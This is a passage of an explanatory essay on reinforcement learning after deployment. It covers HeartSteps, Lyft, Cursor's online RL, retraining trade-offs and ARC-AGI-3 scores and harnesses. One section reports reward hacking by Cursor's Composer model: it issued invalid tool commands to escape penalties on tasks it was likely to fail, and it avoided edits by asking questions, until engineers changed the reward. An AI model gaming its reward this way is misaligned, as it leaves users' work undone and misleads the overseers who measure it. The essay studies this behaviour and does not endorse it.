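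The self-prediction test has no outside environment and no reward apart from the score itself. Its designers speculate that a learner with a high score could also learn other goals of similar complexity, but they haven't shown this. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) criticize more familiar benchmarks for changing in unnatural ways and not really placing a small learner in a big world. This criticism seems to apply to the photograph tasks, because each pair of categories is unrelated to the next. These tasks show that a standard network can lose its ability to learn, but they don't measure how quickly that would happen to a robot in a real building.

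## Evidence from deployed and frontier systems

Deployed systems face changes that nobody designed as a test, but engineers also watch these systems and intervene, which may be why a system copes with a change. Performance is also harder to measure. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo et al., 2026) points out that nobody can observe a deployed learner's regret, because that would require knowing the reward the best policy would have received. A team can only compare the learner with alternatives.

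### A learner with few chances to learn

HeartSteps is a health program that encourages people to walk more. Several times a day, it uses data from a phone and a wearable device to decide whether to send a walking suggestion. Gazi and colleagues, some of whom work on the project, describe four deployments. The first was for sedentary adults in the US Midwest, the second and third for adults with stage 1 hypertension in the Northwest, and the fourth for adults with obesity in the Southwest. The technology and the content of the suggestions also changed over the four deployments.

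In the first deployment, the system decided whether to send a suggestion at random, with fixed 60-40 odds, instead of using a learner. The team used the results to estimate how suggestions affect walking. In the second and third, a bandit algorithm learned separately for each participant. Its reward combined steps in the next 30 minutes with an estimate of later effects, since a suggestion that gets someone walking now may also annoy them. One participant provides too little data to learn those later effects, so the team estimated them in advance using data from everyone in the first deployment. The team also used that data to choose the learner's inputs, set its prior and build simulators for comparing algorithms.

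The learner therefore only had to adjust to how one participant responded, while people supplied almost everything that depended on long experience. Gazi and colleagues think this probably introduced some bias, because the new participants differed from the old ones, but it made learning feasible in the time available.

The learner also kept the probability of each action away from 0 and 1, so that its data would be useful for planning the next deployment. This makes regret grow linearly. If the minimum probability were 10%, the learner would take the worse action at least one time in ten, however much it had learned. The team chose this loss deliberately, but someone who judged the learner by regret alone would think it was faulty.

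Between deployments, the team removed suggestions that didn't work, added sensors and changed the reward. The learner couldn't have done any of this, because its actions, observations and reward were fixed before it started. It also couldn't explore freely without risking a trap, because a participant who gets too many messages may delete the app.

Designers in this field often use a model they know is too simple, because a more accurate one would need more data than they can collect. Gazi and colleagues warn that this can make behaviour unstable. They cite work on LinUCB, the bandit algorithm that picked the wrong action for 50 million rounds in an earlier example. If the true rewards aren't linear, LinUCB's choices in a given situation may never settle, and two runs in the same environment can behave differently.

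### Learners that change their own surroundings

A ride-hailing company has far more data, but every decision it makes affects the next one, because sending a driver across town changes which drivers are near the next customer. In 2021, Lyft introduced an algorithm for matching drivers to riders that kept updating its value estimates from live results. According to Lyft's own figures, the system let drivers complete millions more rides per year and increased annual revenue by over \$30 million. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi describe the case in *Position* (2026), which argues for continual learning after deployment.

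Lyft tested the algorithm by repeatedly switching between matching policies in live operation. This test gives much better evidence than a comparison with the previous year, when demand may have been different. The test is still imperfect because each policy starts with the drivers wherever the other left them.

Recommendation systems can change people's preferences as well as their location. If a system keeps suggesting one kind of video, its users may come to like that kind more. When the click rate rises, the learner may have learned what people already wanted or changed what they want, and click data alone can't distinguish the two.

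### Training on programmers' reactions

The company behind the code editor Cursor has published two accounts of training on live user feedback. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it has an expected reward of

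$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so the model should make a suggestion only if $p$ is above 25%.

Cursor's training method estimates how a small change to the model would affect its reward, but the estimate is valid only if the data came from the current version, so each update makes the earlier data out of date. Cursor deals with this shift by releasing the new version to users and collecting fresh data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle. This is practical because the model handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. HeartSteps, by contrast, gets only a few decisions per person per day.

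The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$), so the model had mainly learned when to suggest nothing.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. Cursor trains it first in simulated programming environments and then on interactions with real users. A simulator can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but not the user, so training on real users removes one source of distributional shift. Cursor can release an updated version about every five hours. In a live comparison, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

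Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success. Attempting the task has an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid command effectively counts as 0 because the example is discarded. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and stopped only when the engineers started counting them as failures. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward again.

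In both cases the learner found behaviour that earned more of the reward it was given, but the engineers had specified the wrong reward, so these aren't failures of effectiveness in Kosoy's sense. Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are harder to hide in live use, because real users object when their work doesn't get done. But users' objections affect the learner only if the reward reflects them, and in both cases engineers had to make the correction.

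It is also unclear how much of Cursor's system counts as the learner. Each version of the model is frozen for a few hours, so only the model and the training process together keep learning. The company also tests each new version before release and holds it back if it is significantly worse, so human engineers protect the system from some bad updates.

### The case against freezing a policy

Most well-known reinforcement learners stopped learning before they faced their opponents. AlphaGo (Go), OpenAI Five (the video game Dota 2) and GT Sophy (simulated car racing) all beat top human players with fixed policies. Gazi and colleagues attribute GT Sophy's success partly to an accurate simulator and a basic problem that hardly changes from race to race.

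Behdin and colleagues argue that most deployments are less forgiving. They identify four sources of change:

- The system's own actions alter what it meets later, as at Lyft.
- The environment changes for other reasons, such as the seasons, worn machinery or new regulations.
- The people in charge change the goal, for instance by adding a safety rule.
- The system meets situations that its training never included, among them rare disasters that it may have treated as impossible.

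The last of these can happen even in a world with fixed rules, if that world is too large for the system to represent, so it concerns non-realizability as much as distributional shift.

Robots trained in simulation can encounter several of these problems at once. The simulator models friction and sensor delays slightly wrong, and the robot's joints later wear out. Better methods have reduced the need for real-world data, from 580,000 samples to 5,000 in one grasping task, but the policy usually still stops learning after training.

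Behdin and colleagues mainly argue that when a system cannot reach the optimal policy but still has a reliable reward signal after deployment, the best learner will never stop learning, because no policy it could settle on is optimal. They exempt cases like a checkers program that already plays perfectly. In their experiment, a simulated pendulum's joint gradually rusted. A frozen policy eventually failed, while a learner that kept updating maintained its performance.

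The conclusion doesn't quite follow from those two conditions, because the argument also needs some pattern over time that the learner can track. Suppose a robot's network is too small to tell two kinds of room apart, and the left switch is correct in 60% of rooms. The network can't represent the optimal policy, which would treat the two kinds differently. If the rooms arrive in random order, the best this robot can do is always choose left, and it gains nothing by learning further. Continued learning helps if the rooms arrive in long runs of one kind, because the robot can then follow its recent results.

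Even where such a pattern exists, a particular learner may do worse by continuing to update, for example because its network loses plasticity. The practical alternative is to retrain a frozen policy from time to time. Behdin and colleagues accept that this is a legitimate way to learn, but object that people usually decide when to retrain, so the system adapts only when they notice a need.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose drift makes a frozen policy lose an extra 0.1% of the achievable daily reward with each day since its last training, and each retraining costs as much as 10% of one day's reward. If the engineers retrain every $n$ days, the average daily loss in percent is about

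$$0.05n+\frac{10}{n}.$$

The total loss is lowest, at 1.4%, when the model is retrained about every 14 days. A continual learner is better only if its combined loss from errors, exploration and monitoring is below 1.4%. Faster drift or cheaper retraining shortens the best interval. Cursor's two-hour cycle is hard to distinguish from continual learning.

Safety is another argument for freezing a policy. Engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release, whereas a learner may change after the test. Behdin and colleagues respond that a fixed policy can become unsafe as the world changes around it. Cursor compromises by continuing to train but testing every version. A five-hour delay may be acceptable for a programming assistant but too long for a robot whose brakes have started to fail.

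### Learning with fixed weights

A system can also adapt after its weights have stopped changing. The tester from the two-armed bandit is a fixed rule, and its behaviour changes only because its history gets longer. A neural network that receives the history as input can adapt in the same way, which is called in-context reinforcement learning.

Training a network on thousands of different bandits, without telling it which arm is better, can produce a network that learns about a new bandit while its weights stay the same. Always choosing the same arm would be wrong about half the time, so training favours networks that use the payouts they have seen so far.

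Language models may learn a similar ability from text. The user describes the situation and lists what has happened so far, and the model picks the next action. Gazi and colleagues describe a 2022 study of a GPT-based model that alternated between written reasoning and actions. After seeing only a few demonstrations, it beat conventionally trained reinforcement learners on two simulated benchmarks.

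In 2024, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could explore in simple bandit problems (*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*). The only set-up that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning and a separate program that summarised each arm's results. When the model had to work from the raw history, it did not explore reliably.

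Limited memory can also make a learner keep losing reward. Suppose a learner judges two arms only by their payouts in its last 1,000 rounds. To keep 100 results from the worse arm in that window, it has to pull that arm one round in ten. If the average payouts are 0.6 and 0.5, it loses an average of 0.01 per round for as long as it runs. Over a million rounds it loses 10,000 units, compared with about 1,000 for the tester. The learner could avoid this by storing four running totals, the pulls and payouts of each arm, which are all the tester needs.

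Behdin and colleagues consider it an open question whether a system with a finite context can explore, and trace results back to the decisions that caused them, over a long deployment. This matters for Kosoy's question of whether a policy alone is an agent, because the answer depends on how well a frozen network can explore an unfamiliar environment and learn to act well there.

### Games without instructions

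ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this ability. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 as a set of 135 turn-based games that come without rules or a stated goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers \$2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level that the system completes, it receives

$$\min\Big\{1,\Big(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{system's actions}}\Big)^2\Big\},$$

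and later levels count for more. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that needs 20 actions where that player needed 10 therefore scores 25% on the level, so trying everything earns very little.

Humans solved all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

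In the first published results on ARC-AGI-3, the best AI system, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. The ARC Prize Foundation's revised paper of April 2026 raised the best launch score to 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported in July that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. ARC Prize published the newest results in September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

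| System | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games only | July | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Every leading model had scored below 1% on the benchmark, but within six months it was nearly saturated. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. A frozen language model with the right support can now do whatever exploration these games require.

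### Where the adaptation happens

A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model keep notes of its choice. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses a long history into a summary. Astra's best scores with the two harnesses come from different reasoning settings, but that difference explains little of the gap. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other.

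OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. Once the history became too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with summaries almost tripled the score on the public games and cut the model's output to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in a high score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra have since confirmed that these features make a large difference.

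With the standard harness, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much it was set to reason before each move. With the provider's features, they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. This is probably because a model with poor memory has to spend much of its effort recovering what it had already worked out.

Changing the harness doesn't change the network's weights, so the difference must come from the information the network receives from earlier moves. The harness determines how much of the history the network can act on, so one network with two harnesses amounts to two policies. Turner treated a network and its sampling procedure as the policy, but for these systems the policy also has to include the memory.

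Some harnesses contain the solution the model is supposed to find. In one test, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Most of the adaptation in that test had evidently come from the people who built the harness. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. Astra's memory features are general settings of this kind, so its score doesn't come from knowledge of the games built into them.

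Astra's notes also provide some evidence about whether it meets the algorithmic definition of an agent. They recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and sequences of planned moves. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. Astra was learning a model, planning with it and correcting it, in a form that people can read. Written notes may not reflect the computation that selects a move, but the programs are stronger evidence because Astra wrote them to choose moves and test predictions.

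### How unfamiliar were the games?

The games that determine the official ARC-AGI-3 score aren't public, but their general format is, so developers of later models could have trained on similar puzzles without seeing the actual test. The Decoder compares Opus 5's result with its score on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a Witness game that combined rules in an unusual way. The designer of Witness thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same type, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

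Nobody can check whether a new game belongs to Astra's hypothesis class, as one could for a learner with an explicit class, because nobody has a list of the environments Astra's weights prepare it for. A high score may mean that the model copes well with environments outside its class, or that training has made the class wide enough to include these games. In the second case, the score wouldn't show what happens under non-realizability.

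The score doesn't measure regret either, because it compares the system with human players rather than with a policy that knew the rules from the start. It also gives no extra credit for beating the human figure. Astra could score almost 100% and still use many more actions than necessary. ARC Prize adds that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. A player in a deterministic game can learn a rule from one clear observation, whereas the tester needed hundreds of pulls to distinguish a payout rate of 0.6 from 0.5.

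There is less evidence about language models that learn while making decisions about people. One proposal for studies like HeartSteps would let a model veto a walking suggestion after reading a participant's message, such as "my leg is sore today", which contains information that step counts don't. But as of January 2026, Gazi and colleagues knew of no study in which a language model had itself chosen from a fixed set of actions in a live learning loop with real users. The most similar medical systems, which ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis, had been evaluated only on simulated patients and benchmark cases.
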